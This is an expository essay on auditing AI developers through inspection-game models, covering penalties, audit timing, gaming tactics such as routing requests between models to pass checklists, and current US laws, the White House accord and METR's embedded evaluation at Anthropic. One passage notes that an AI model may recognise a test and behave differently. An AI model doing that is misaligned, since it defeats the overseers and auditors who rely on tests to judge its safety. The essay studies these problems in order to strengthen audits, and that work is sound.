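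### When the auditor can't keep up

An auditor with no conflict of interest may still have too few staff to do its job. After a mine accident in Soma killed 301 people in 2014, Turkey's mining authority said it could afford to audit less than a quarter of the country's mines each year. Özdoğan and Barlo (2021) cite this case in *Inducing Good Behavior via Reputation* and add that an auditor responsible for the Soma mine also worked for the company that owned it.

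Firms can learn about an inspector's limits from the audits that don't happen. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models an inspector that is either capable or constrained. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate, while a capable one can audit more often by trying harder, though something may still prevent it from auditing in any given round. The firm sees whether an audit takes place, and the relationship ends if an audit finds a violation.

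Suppose a capable inspector that does its best completes an audit in 60% of rounds and a constrained one in 10%. The firm starts with a 0.2 probability that the inspector is constrained, so it expects an audit with probability

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5.

The firm gains 1 from a violation that goes uncaught and loses 4 from one that is caught, and an audit detects half of all violations. If the firm ignores later rounds, it violates when it puts the probability of an audit below 0.4. One missed audit lowers the firm's estimate from 0.5 to 0.42, and a second lowers it to 0.32. After two missed audits the firm therefore violates, even if the inspector is capable and has been trying its hardest. A capable inspector would miss two audits in a row 16% of the time.

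Lukyanov calls this combination of maximum effort and weak deterrence a capacity trap. The inspector can't escape it by trying harder, because the firm sees only audits, not effort. Lukyanov proves that under certain conditions a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium, provided the inspector does not already think the firm too likely to be committed to compliance. This holds however patient the players are, as long as they discount the future at all, but if they are patient the run may have to be extremely long. Lukyanov does not prove that such a run will eventually occur.

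A completed audit can break the pattern. In the example, one clean audit after two missed ones raises the expected probability of an audit from 0.32 to 0.51. It also makes the inspector more confident that the firm is honest, which may weaken the inspector's reason to try hard later. Outsiders who see only a list of violations can't tell a clean audit from a missed one, so they would learn much more from a public record of completed audits.

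Lukyanov's results also favour improving the worst inspectors over improving the best. Suppose the constrained inspector completes 30% of audits and the capable one 55%. The firm still starts out expecting an audit with probability 0.5, but it now takes five missed audits, instead of two, to push this below 0.4. An AI auditor might therefore keep enough staff in reserve to carry out a basic audit of every release, even in a month with several.

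Özdoğan and Barlo reach a more hopeful conclusion about a different situation. Their regulator either is always diligent or acts strategically, and inspections cost it money. It faces a series of short-sighted firms, each of which acts once and sees only whether the regulator has caught anyone before. If the regulator's reputation for diligence is high enough, the firms comply. Later firms then learn nothing from the lack of detections, because there was nothing to catch, and the regulator's reputation survives even if it stops inspecting. In every equilibrium, a very patient regulator ends up deterring bad behaviour at almost no long-run cost.

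This doesn't work reliably against a single patient firm that is audited repeatedly. Such a firm can occasionally break the rules to test the regulator, and it remembers each time it isn't caught. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the regulator is diligent, and a diligent regulator would catch each violation half the time. After five undetected violations, that probability falls to 0.22. Özdoğan and Barlo show that if the firm experiments like this even very rarely, and both sides are patient enough, lasting good behaviour can't be an equilibrium.

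An AI developer is much more like the patient firm. It deals with the same auditors for years, can try small breaches first, and usually knows whether an audit took place because the auditor needs its cooperation. An AI auditor therefore shouldn't expect its reputation alone to deter breaches.

### Rewarding auditors for what they prevent

Paying auditors a bounty for every breach they catch may fail to make them look harder, as Bova and colleagues (2024) explain in *Both eyes open*. In their model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one catches none and saves 1 in costs. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have, and both auditors and companies tend to copy whatever has worked for others. When auditors are good, companies behave safely, so the auditors earn no bounties. The auditors then stop investing in better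 methods, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues propose instead that the government pay auditors for each company they audit, and take the money back if it finds unsafe behaviour that they missed. Any payment above 1 makes it worthwhile to be a good auditor, even if there is nothing to catch. This improves safety in the model, though some auditors are still bad. Paying much more would produce more good auditors, but they would also slow companies down when the risks are too low to justify it. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat also avoids the problem with bounties, since an auditor could earn it by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

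This scheme is weak because it relies on the government to discover what the auditor missed. If the government discovered only half of the auditor's failures, a poor auditor would keep half its payments on average, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues therefore say that governments would need a strong capacity of their own to monitor the AI market.

### What each remedy costs

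If a third party assigns auditors and pays them from a common pool, auditors have less reason to please developers. Mathis and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for credit ratings, the "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform stands between the issuer and the agency. The main drawbacks are a loss of choice and the risk that developers will put pressure on the platform instead. The platform also has to set the fee. If the fee is too low, auditors will skimp on the work, as they did in Gujarat, and if it only just covers their costs, they lose little when the platform drops them.

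Repeat audits make cheating riskier for the auditor, but they need a second auditor that is competent and has no stake in the result. The Gujarat colleges were suitable partly because they never audited the same class of plants themselves. In AI, a second team would also need access to the same confidential information, which would raise the risk of leaks.

Rotation looks weak on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, since a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation works better if the new auditor has a reason to expose the old one's mistakes. *What's in a Name?* (Basu and Shekhar, 2017) studies this inside accounting firms, where a new partner takes over each client every five years. When audit reports don't name the partner in charge, one partner's bad audit damages everyone's reputation, so a successor who discovers it has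 a reason to report it. Naming partners, as the United States began to do in 2017, makes them more careful about their own work but less interested in exposing each other. Basu and Shekhar suggest paying the offender's penalty to the partner who reports the false audit. For AI audits, the larger drawback of rotation is probably losing the months of knowledge the old team has built up.

Making auditors liable for false certificates gives them a share of the public's loss, but it also punishes honest mistakes. In the earlier example, the auditor certified a model after eight clean audits with a belief of 0.81, so such certificates would be wrong 19% of the time. If the auditor had to pay 4 for each wrong one, it would need to charge about 0.76 more per certificate to break even. One large claim could bankrupt a small auditor, which would then have little reason to care about losses larger than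 it could pay. Limiting liability to careless work would be fairer, but courts would need to know what careful work looks like, and the methods for many AI audits aren't yet standardised.

Public auditors don't depend on developers for their income. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares auditing in nine high-risk settings and finds that public bodies did more of the work where risks were serious, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation were the clearest cases. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks and require deep access to a model. Private auditors under public supervision could check company governance, security and simpler aspects of model behaviour. The comparison describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure how well each arrangement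 performs.

Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff for this, with up to a dozen auditors working on a single threat. Public bodies are also slow to hire and reassign people, and one without enough staff could fall into Lukyanov's capacity trap. A government could reduce the burden by letting private firms do most audits and having its own staff recheck a random sample. In Gujarat, rechecking one reading in five was enough when the auditors' pay and assignments no longer depended on the plants.

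## When to audit, what to test and how to punish

An honest, well-paid auditor still has to decide when to inspect, and the developer will try to predict that decision. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

### Why heavier penalties may change nothing

Suppose the auditor has certified a developer for a single round and can inspect it at a cost of 0.5. Assume for now that an inspection always detects a breach if there is one, in time for the auditor to withdraw the certificate and get 0 instead of −4. The developer gains 1 from a breach and loses 4 if the auditor finds it.

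Neither side can be predictable in equilibrium, as in Achim and Knoepfle's model of trust and oversight. The auditor randomises only if the cost of an inspection equals the harm it prevents on average, so the probability of a breach must be 0.5 / 4 = 12.5%. The developer randomises only if its expected loss from a breach equals its gain, so the auditor must inspect with probability 1 / 4 = 25%.

If the developer's loss doubles to 8, the probability of an inspection falls to 12.5%, but the probability of a breach stays at 12.5%, because it depends only on the auditor's costs and benefits. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for a general game between drivers and the police. A higher fine makes drivers slow down at first, but the police then patrol less, and drivers end up speeding as often as before. Rewarding drivers for obeying the law has no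 lasting effect either. In the audit example, halving the cost of an inspection would halve the probability of a breach.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern when both players are AI models. One model answers a question and the other decides whether to check the answer. Suppose the checking model gains 1 for catching a bad answer, loses 0.1 for each check and loses another 0.2 if the answer it checked was good. In equilibrium the answering model gives a good answer (1 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.2) = 75% of the time, whatever the penalty for a bad one. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a controller that kept adjusting both models' rewards during training. This reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%, but regulators can't revise their penalties nearly as often.

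Tsebelis's result depends on the details of the game. Spengler's *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (2012) cites several replies in which penalties do matter, and adds a game with a briber, an official and an inspector. When all three randomise, heavier penalties for officials who do what they were bribed to do reduce completed bribery. Heavier penalties for bribers increase it, because people keep offering bribes only if officials become more likely to deliver. If a developer might bribe an auditor for a lenient certificate, this suggests punishing the auditor who grants it.

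If the auditor can commit to inspecting with a probability of 25%, or very slightly more, the developer complies every time. The auditor's average payoff rises from 0.375 to about 0.875, because it still pays for one inspection in four but no longer suffers harm. If the developer's loss is 8, the auditor needs only half as many inspections and gets about 0.94, so with commitment, the heavier penalty helps the auditor.

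Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* for an auditor who commits to a separate audit rate for each kind of claim, such as each level of income reported on a benefit application. Heavier penalties and cheaper audits can then only help the auditor, even if the applicants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it.

### Inspecting a developer one already trusts

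Commitment matters most when a developer has a good record. Suppose the auditor believes, based on the record, that the chance of a breach is only 5%. Even an inspection that always detects a breach would prevent an average harm of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is less than its cost of 0.5. With a detection rate of 0.25, it would prevent only 0.05. At that rate, the auditor would never pay more than 0.2 for an inspection, however likely it thought a breach was, because an auditor with serious doubts would do better to refuse the certificate.

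If the developer knows that a good record exempts it from inspection, it can stop complying, which leads to the cycles of trust and neglect described earlier.

The auditor must therefore commit to both carrying out the inspection and acting on the result. If a popular model has only an even chance of being withdrawn after a failed audit, the developer has as little to fear as if the detection rate were half as high. The promise to act is probably harder to keep, because withdrawing a model that millions of people use could be extremely expensive, while skipping an inspection saves only its cost. One way to make both promises more credible is to pay for the audits in advance and let each certificate expire unless a clean audit renews it, so that nobody has to take the unpopular step of withdrawing the certificate.

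Committing to an audit policy in advance has a drawback when the auditor can repair the damage. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach compare an enforcer who announces a policy in advance with one who waits to see how much non-compliance there is and then responds. An auditor that has promised a fixed number of inspections may have too few staff left to help fix a serious security flaw it discovers. A sensible rule would set a minimum amount of inspection and leave the auditor free to do more.

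### How much inspection is enough

A strategic developer complies if

inspection probability × detection rate × loss if found ≥ gain from a breach.

A developer caught in a breach loses the amount of any fine and the value of the future business it would forfeit. In the numerical example, the developer gains 1 from a breach. If its future certificates are worth 9 and the detection rate is 0.25, the auditor has to inspect with a probability of at least 1 / (0.25 × 9), or about 44%, to deter the breach.

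If the developer's future business is worth only 1, even an inspection in every round is not enough, because the developer's expected loss is only 0.25. A fine of at least 3 would then be necessary, since 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1.

| Detection rate | Inspection probability needed if future business is worth 9 | Fine needed if future business is worth 1 and the auditor inspects every round |
|---|---|---|
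| 0.25 | 44% | 3 |
| 0.50 | 22% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.11 |

Better detection can therefore replace most of the inspections or most of the fine. A fine is also the only part of the developer's loss that can grow with the stakes. If one release is worth ten times the usual amount, a breach gains the developer 10. With future business worth 9 and a detection rate of 0.25, the fine must be at least 31 to deter the breach, even if an inspection is certain.

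A company close to insolvency has little future business to lose and may be unable to pay a fine. The auditor or regulator could instead require a deposit before each release and return it after a clean audit.

False alarms make the condition harder to meet, because a developer that complies may also suffer the penalty. Deterrence then depends on the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. If 10% of inspections of a complying developer raise a false alarm, the necessary inspection probability rises from 44% to 1 / (0.15 × 9), or 74%. A complying developer then loses an average of 0.74 × 0.10 × 9 ≈ 0.67 per round, which is two thirds of what its certificate is worth. An auditor with a test this unreliable should confirm a failure by another method before punishing anyone.

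The developer may also be able to lower the detection rate. Heyes (1994) points out that a regulator can make its inspections more thorough, but the firm may influence how easy it is to inspect. Suppose a developer can reduce the detection rate from 0.25 to 0.15 by keeping poor records, which lowers its payoff by 0.2. With inspections in 44% of rounds, its expected loss from a breach falls from 1 to 0.6, and it gains 0.2 by breaching, even after subtracting the loss from poor records. An auditor should therefore treat missing records as a failure in themselves.

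### Fixed and random dates

The US Environmental Protection Agency used to measure particle pollution at many sites only once every six days, on dates that it published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air was dirtier on the days without measurements, especially where a city was at risk of breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on the monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to reduce pollution when it was being measured. This would lower the readings without anyone having to falsify them.

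An AI developer could do the same with anything it can change quickly, such as how many people watch for misuse or how strictly a filter blocks dangerous requests. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds. When the firm knows which rounds will be audited, it reports honestly in those and exaggerates by five percentage points in the rest. None of the five audit policies in the simulation ever caught it.

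When the audit dates were secret, the firm knew only that the auditor would choose four rounds at random. The auditor caught a firm that exaggerated in every round after 1.3 rounds on average, and one that tried to guess the dates after 2.1, catching both in all 30 runs. The simulation gives the firm no payoffs, so it shows which tactics work but not which ones a firm would choose.

Random dates work less well if the developer can count the inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. Suppose an auditor has one visit for four quarters, and the developer wants to breach in one of them. The developer gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 4 if the auditor visits in the same quarter, since the auditor then always finds the breach. In equilibrium, the auditor visits in each of the first three quarters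 with probability 1/8 and saves the visit for the last quarter with probability 5/8. The auditor tends to wait because the developer can breach safely once the visit is over.

Commitment helps the auditor here too. Suppose the auditor loses 1 if a breach goes unnoticed and 0.5 if it catches the breach. Without commitment, the developer sometimes breaches before the visit, and the auditor's expected loss is about 0.86. If the auditor commits to the same lottery, the developer complies until the visit and then breaches only if there is time left. That happens in three years out of eight, so the auditor's expected loss falls to 0.375. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls such an inspector a leader, because it announces its strategy and the other side responds. The developer has to be able to check that the lottery is genuine, which is possible if, for instance, the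 auditor uses the numbers from a public draw.

An auditor with a more flexible budget can avoid the unguarded months by deciding at random each month whether to audit. Suppose a breach gains the developer 1 over a full year, its future business is worth 9 and an audit has a 0.25 chance of detecting the breach. A 3.7% chance of an audit each month is then enough to deter the breach, which works out to 0.44 audits a year on average. Nearly two years in three would pass without an audit, but the developer would never know that it was safe to breach.

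In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz study a firm whose quality changes slowly and an inspector who can commit to a schedule. Regular reviews are best when the main purpose is to keep the public informed, because evidence about quality goes out of date at a predictable rate. But a firm that has just passed a scheduled review can relax, so random inspections are best when the main purpose is to make the firm put in effort. The best schedule may also combine the two, with a period without inspections after each one, followed by random inspections.

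For AI, this suggests that auditors should hold reviews at fixed times for the parts of a developer's work that change slowly, such as its training methods and internal rules, and check its daily safeguards at random times. Just before a release is also a natural time for an audit, but the developer will expect it, so that audit should concentrate on what the developer couldn't have changed in preparation.

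### What to announce

Secrecy can waste a small inspection budget. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear asked whether the police should tell drivers where they are patrolling. If the police have too few cars to deter speeding everywhere, secret patrols may not deter it anywhere, while announced patrols at least deter it on the roads they cover.

Whether an auditor should keep its choice of areas secret depends on how many it can check. Suppose a developer could breach in any of ten areas, and the auditor has to check an area with a probability of at least 44% to deter a breach there. If the auditor can check only two areas per round and chooses them secretly from all ten, each area has a 20% chance of being checked and the developer breaches in every one. If the auditor announces that it will choose two from a list of four, each area on the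 list has a 50% chance and the developer complies in those four. An auditor that can check five areas should keep its choice secret, because each of the ten then has a 50% chance of being checked, which is enough to deter breaches in all of them.

The auditor must also decide whether to reveal how many tests it will run in total. *Governing AI Forgetting*, the model of audits for data removal mentioned earlier, compares an auditor who announces this number with one who keeps it secret. A secret number can't influence how thoroughly the company removes the data, so the auditor chooses the number that maximizes its income from fines minus the cost of the tests.

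As a result, the auditor may run fewer tests for a large breach than for a moderate one. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test, and measure how much influence the data may still have on a scale where 0 means complete removal. At 0.05, a breach is so hard to detect that the auditor runs no tests. At 0.2 it runs about seven, but at 1 it runs only three, because such a large breach is easy to find. In equilibrium, the auditor may also run fewer tests when more people ask for their data to be removed, because the company responds by removing data less thoroughly, which takes fewer tests to detect.

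Announcing the number of tests always raises the auditor's payoff, because the auditor can then take the company's reaction into account. But it doesn't always improve compliance. An auditor that cares mainly about costs and income from fines announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company removes less data. Since this auditor counts fines as income, its higher payoff is weak evidence that the public is better off. In the same model, each increase in the fine improves compliance by less than the one before.

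Auditors can publish how often they inspect without publishing the dates. Publishing the rate lets them commit to it, and keeping the dates secret prevents the developer from complying only when it expects a visit.

### Tests that a developer can recognise or choose

Keeping the audit date secret doesn't help if the product can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

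The official test had a detection rate close to zero for this kind of breach, so under the deterrence condition no number of tests and no fine for failing them could have prevented it. The road tests worked because the car could not distinguish them from normal use. An AI model may similarly recognise a test, with or without its developer's encouragement. Auditors can make this harder by drawing test questions from real use, and they can compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of what it does for customers.

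A developer can also choose which model to put forward. LMArena runs a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In April 2025, researchers from Cohere and several universities reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before it released its Llama 4 models. A developer could try many variants and publish the score of only one. LMArena disputed the analysis, replying that all developers could test models before release and that this helped them find the versions people liked best.

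Both sides are partly right, because the top-scoring of many variants may be better or just luckier. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will then overstate the model's quality by about 20 points on average. If the variants differ in quality, some of the lead is real. Testing the chosen variant again with new votes would remove most of the luck, and publishing the number of variants tested would show readers how much selection there was.

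The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one that customers get. Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena that was tuned for conversation and different from the one it released to the public, and LMArena changed its rules after complaints. A certificate should therefore identify the exact model it covers, and the auditor should check that the developer is still running that model.

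The same kind of selection is possible with a single model if the developer can choose how to calculate the result. In one of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, the firm makes five defensible estimates of the same figure and reports the highest, which exaggerates the result by about 4.5 percentage points. An auditor that checks every third round catches this after 2.7 rounds on average, but its test accuses an honest firm by chance in about 5% of audits. If the auditor demands stronger evidence in each audit to reduce these false accusations, detection takes 4.2 rounds on average.

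The firm can also avoid detection by providing less evidence. With a sample of 1,000 cases, the auditor in the simulation attributes a gap of up to about 3 percentage points to chance. With 100 cases, it has to accept a gap of almost 10 points. A firm that exaggerates by 5 points therefore fails with the large sample and passes with the small one, even if the auditor checks every round. Requiring at least 500 cases stops this tactic at the first audit, though it would also count against a developer whose product really has few users.

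### Penalties that depend on the record

The law may cap fines below what the deterrence condition requires. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington showed that a regulator can still obtain some compliance by treating firms according to their records.

Suppose the largest possible fine is 2, a breach gains a developer 1, and an inspection detects a breach with probability 0.5. If the auditor inspects every developer in 60% of rounds, the expected fine is only 0.6, so without other penalties they all breach. Suppose instead that the auditor divides the developers into two groups. It inspects the relaxed group in 20% of rounds and moves a developer to the strict group when it finds a breach. It inspects the strict group in every round, imposes the full fine for any breach it finds, and releases a developer with probability 0.1 after each clean inspection.

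Developers in the relaxed group still breach, but those in the strict group comply because they want to get out. Each round, a developer has a 0.1 probability of moving to the other group, so in the long run it spends half its time in each. The auditor still inspects 60% of the time on average, which achieved nothing when it spread inspections evenly, but it now gets compliance in 50% of rounds.

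This is worthwhile only for breaches that the public can tolerate for a while. A regulator could use it for late reports or incomplete records, but not for a breach that might cause a catastrophe the first time it happens. Burnat and Davidson also test an auditor who starts inspecting every round after seeing a suspicious gap. When the firm always exaggerates, this approach halves the amount of misreporting in the unaudited rounds compared with regular audits. But if the firm knows when the first audits will take place, it reports honestly then and never triggers the extra ones.

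Heavier penalties can also encourage concealment. In *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, a larger fine gives the firm more reason to hide a breach, but it also lets the regulator inspect less, which makes hiding less useful. The largest possible fine is best only if the second effect is stronger.

Developers have less reason to hide breaches if they are punished less for reporting them. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that this discount need not weaken deterrence. In the numerical example, a developer that breaches has about an 11% chance of losing business worth 9, so its expected loss is 1. The auditor could let a developer that reports its own breach pay a fine of 1 and keep its future business. A breach is then no more attractive than before, but the auditor learns of it at once and can limit the harm.

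The discount for confessing shouldn't reduce the fine for a deliberate breach to zero, since a developer could then breach and confess in every round. It can do so for an honest mistake, because even a small fine might stop a developer from looking for flaws. The fine should therefore depend on whether the developer knew about the flaw before the release, which an auditor can often establish from internal messages and test results.

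Whistleblowers may add more to deterrence than extra audits would, because employees can see what happens in every round. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee reports a breach and the auditor can confirm it. The auditor would then need to inspect only about 5% of rounds, instead of 44%, to bring the total chance of discovery up to the necessary 11%. The 10% figure is invented, but even a modest chance of a report has a large effect when audits detect only a quarter of breaches.

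Whistleblowing depends on employees believing they can report safely. A developer that can dismiss them, sue them or withhold their shares can deter reports more easily than it could improve its safety. It can also limit how many people know about a breach. Whistleblower protection therefore has to cover the people who see the relevant evidence, including contractors, and let them report to someone other than their own managers. Some reports will be wrong, so the auditor needs enough access to check them.

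### Terms that only a safe developer accepts

An auditor can also offer terms that a developer with an unsafe model would rather decline. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator who sees only a model's test results. A developer pays a fee to enter the market, and its licence caps its earnings according to those results.

Suppose the regulator requires a model to pass more than 80% of a certain kind of test. A developer pays a fee of 1 to apply for a licence, which lets it earn 9.3 if its model passes ten independent tests in a row and nothing otherwise. A model with a pass rate of 80% passes all ten with a probability of about 0.107, so its developer expects to earn just under 1 and doesn't apply. A model with a pass rate of 95% passes all ten about 60% of the time, so its developer expects to earn about 5.6 and applies.

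The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which models are good, because the developers sort themselves. But the scheme relies on developers knowing their own pass rates, so it doesn't protect the public from one that sincerely overrates its model. It also assumes that developers care only about average earnings. Under these terms, even a developer with a very good model has a 40% chance of losing its fee, and a small company might not be able to afford that.

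Singh and colleagues prove that terms of this kind can separate developers perfectly only if a random mixture of unacceptable models is always unacceptable too. A single pass rate satisfies this condition, because two models that each pass at most 80% of tests can't average more than 80%. The set of unacceptable results must also include its boundary, as it does here, because a pass rate of exactly 80% is unacceptable.

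A checklist usually doesn't stop a developer from passing by mixing models that would each fail. Suppose a model has to pass more than 80% of biological safety tests and more than 80% of computer security tests. One model passes every biological test but only 70% of the security tests, and another passes every security test but only 70% of the biological tests. Both models fail, but if the developer sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, the combined service passes 85% of both kinds of test.

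From the outside, this service looks just like a single model that passes 85% of each. A regulator that relies on these results has to either accept both the evasive developer and the honest one with the single model, or reject both. More tests of the same service can't distinguish the two, but an auditor who can see how the developer routes requests could test each model on its own.

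## How current audit arrangements for AI developers measure up

None of the main arrangements for auditing AI developers in late 2026 requires a clean audit before release. In the numerical example, a developer earns nothing without a certificate, so being refused one hurts it more than an unfavourable finding hurts a real developer. The auditor can also learn more after an unfavourable finding than after a refusal in the example, because the model is in use anyway and the auditor can keep watching what the developer does.

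Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work on their premises. A bill in Congress would require audits nationwide. Nobody has measured how often any of these arrangements would expose a developer that bluffs, so the judgements here about which bluffs they make harder are inferences from the models.

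### Three state laws, one of which requires audits

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework (a written plan for managing catastrophic risks) and to report serious incidents to the state. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the European Union's AI Act because all depend mainly on what developers disclose about themselves.

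Disclosure makes some bluffs about conduct harder. Once a developer has published its framework, an employee who sees the company ignore it has a specific breach to report, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Bluffing about the model remains much easier, because the developer still runs the tests and decides how to describe them, and neither law requires an outsider to check the results.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which closely resembles the other two laws except for its audit provisions (DLA Piper, 2026). The act takes effect at the start of 2027, but developers need no audit until January 1, 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From then on, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. According to the official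 summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must also cover the risks of models the company uses internally, and the act sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results.

A compliance audit is well suited to catching bluffs about conduct. A developer that wrote a careful plan and then ignored it would have to hide this from an auditor entitled to see its records. The audit is a weaker check on whether the model is safe, because the developer writes the plan. It could follow a weak plan faithfully and pass every year with an unsafe model.

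The fines under the Illinois law are small relative to developers' revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The smallest developer that needs an audit has revenue of about $1.4 million a day. If an audit detects a quarter of breaches, the deterrence condition implies that a $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth up to $250,000 to the developer. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from the damage a bad published audit would do to the developer's business.

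Illinois also needs competent auditors by 2028, and other states have started to define who counts as competent. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures passed in 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The coalition is a campaign group that advised on some of these bills, so it has reason to present them favourably. A register would at least make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient auditor with no track record.

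### The White House accord and its missing definition

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord initially set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on several with the administration (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

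In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) argues that the accord also leaves out the most important definition, because it calls for independent assessments without saying who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now checking, or agree a scope so narrow that customers mistook a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the accord required accreditation, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. In the earlier example, a developer that could hire three honest auditors and publish the best report got an unsafe model through 27% of the time, and the accord as Desai describes it wouldn't prevent this.

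The board committee may be the accord's most useful feature. Managers who plan to leave in two years have less to lose from a future scandal than the company does, and a committee that reads the auditor's findings makes it harder for them to bluff their own directors. The public gains less, because a developer could keep every promise on time and still bluff outsiders about its conduct or its model.

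### METR inside Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay urging the industry to slow down, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, partly so that outsiders could check whether it had done so. Anthropic has since given six METR staff the deepest access of any voluntary arrangement described here. For its review a year earlier, METR (2025) used internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

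METR's new team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and narrower rights to publish.

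METR's first report under this arrangement shows how access can help an auditor check public claims. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the August report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a research speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public claim of less than 2, a correction that an outsider with only the public version could not have made.

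Such access makes a bluff about conduct harder, because the developer would have to keep deceiving people who can talk to its staff on any working day. It also leaves less room for a bluff about the model, since METR can see models before release and the internal tests behind a public claim. But two and a half people working for eleven weeks is only about half a year of one person's work, and METR spent that time on one question, how much AI was speeding up research, so it could easily have missed a fault elsewhere in the company.

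The public has to take much of the result on trust and has little means of checking METR's own reliability. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, so the usual worry about fees doesn't apply. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises other worries. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff. Banks can't dismiss their examiners, but Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

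The last objection is the most serious one in theory. In Strausz's model, a certifier stays honest because buyers would desert it if they caught it lying, so the public controls what it stands to lose. An embedded evaluator mainly stands to lose its access, which the developer controls. METR's right to publish partly makes up for this, because if Anthropic expelled its evaluators after a critical report, it would draw attention to the report. METR also works with OpenAI and other developers, so its usefulness doesn't depend on one company's goodwill.

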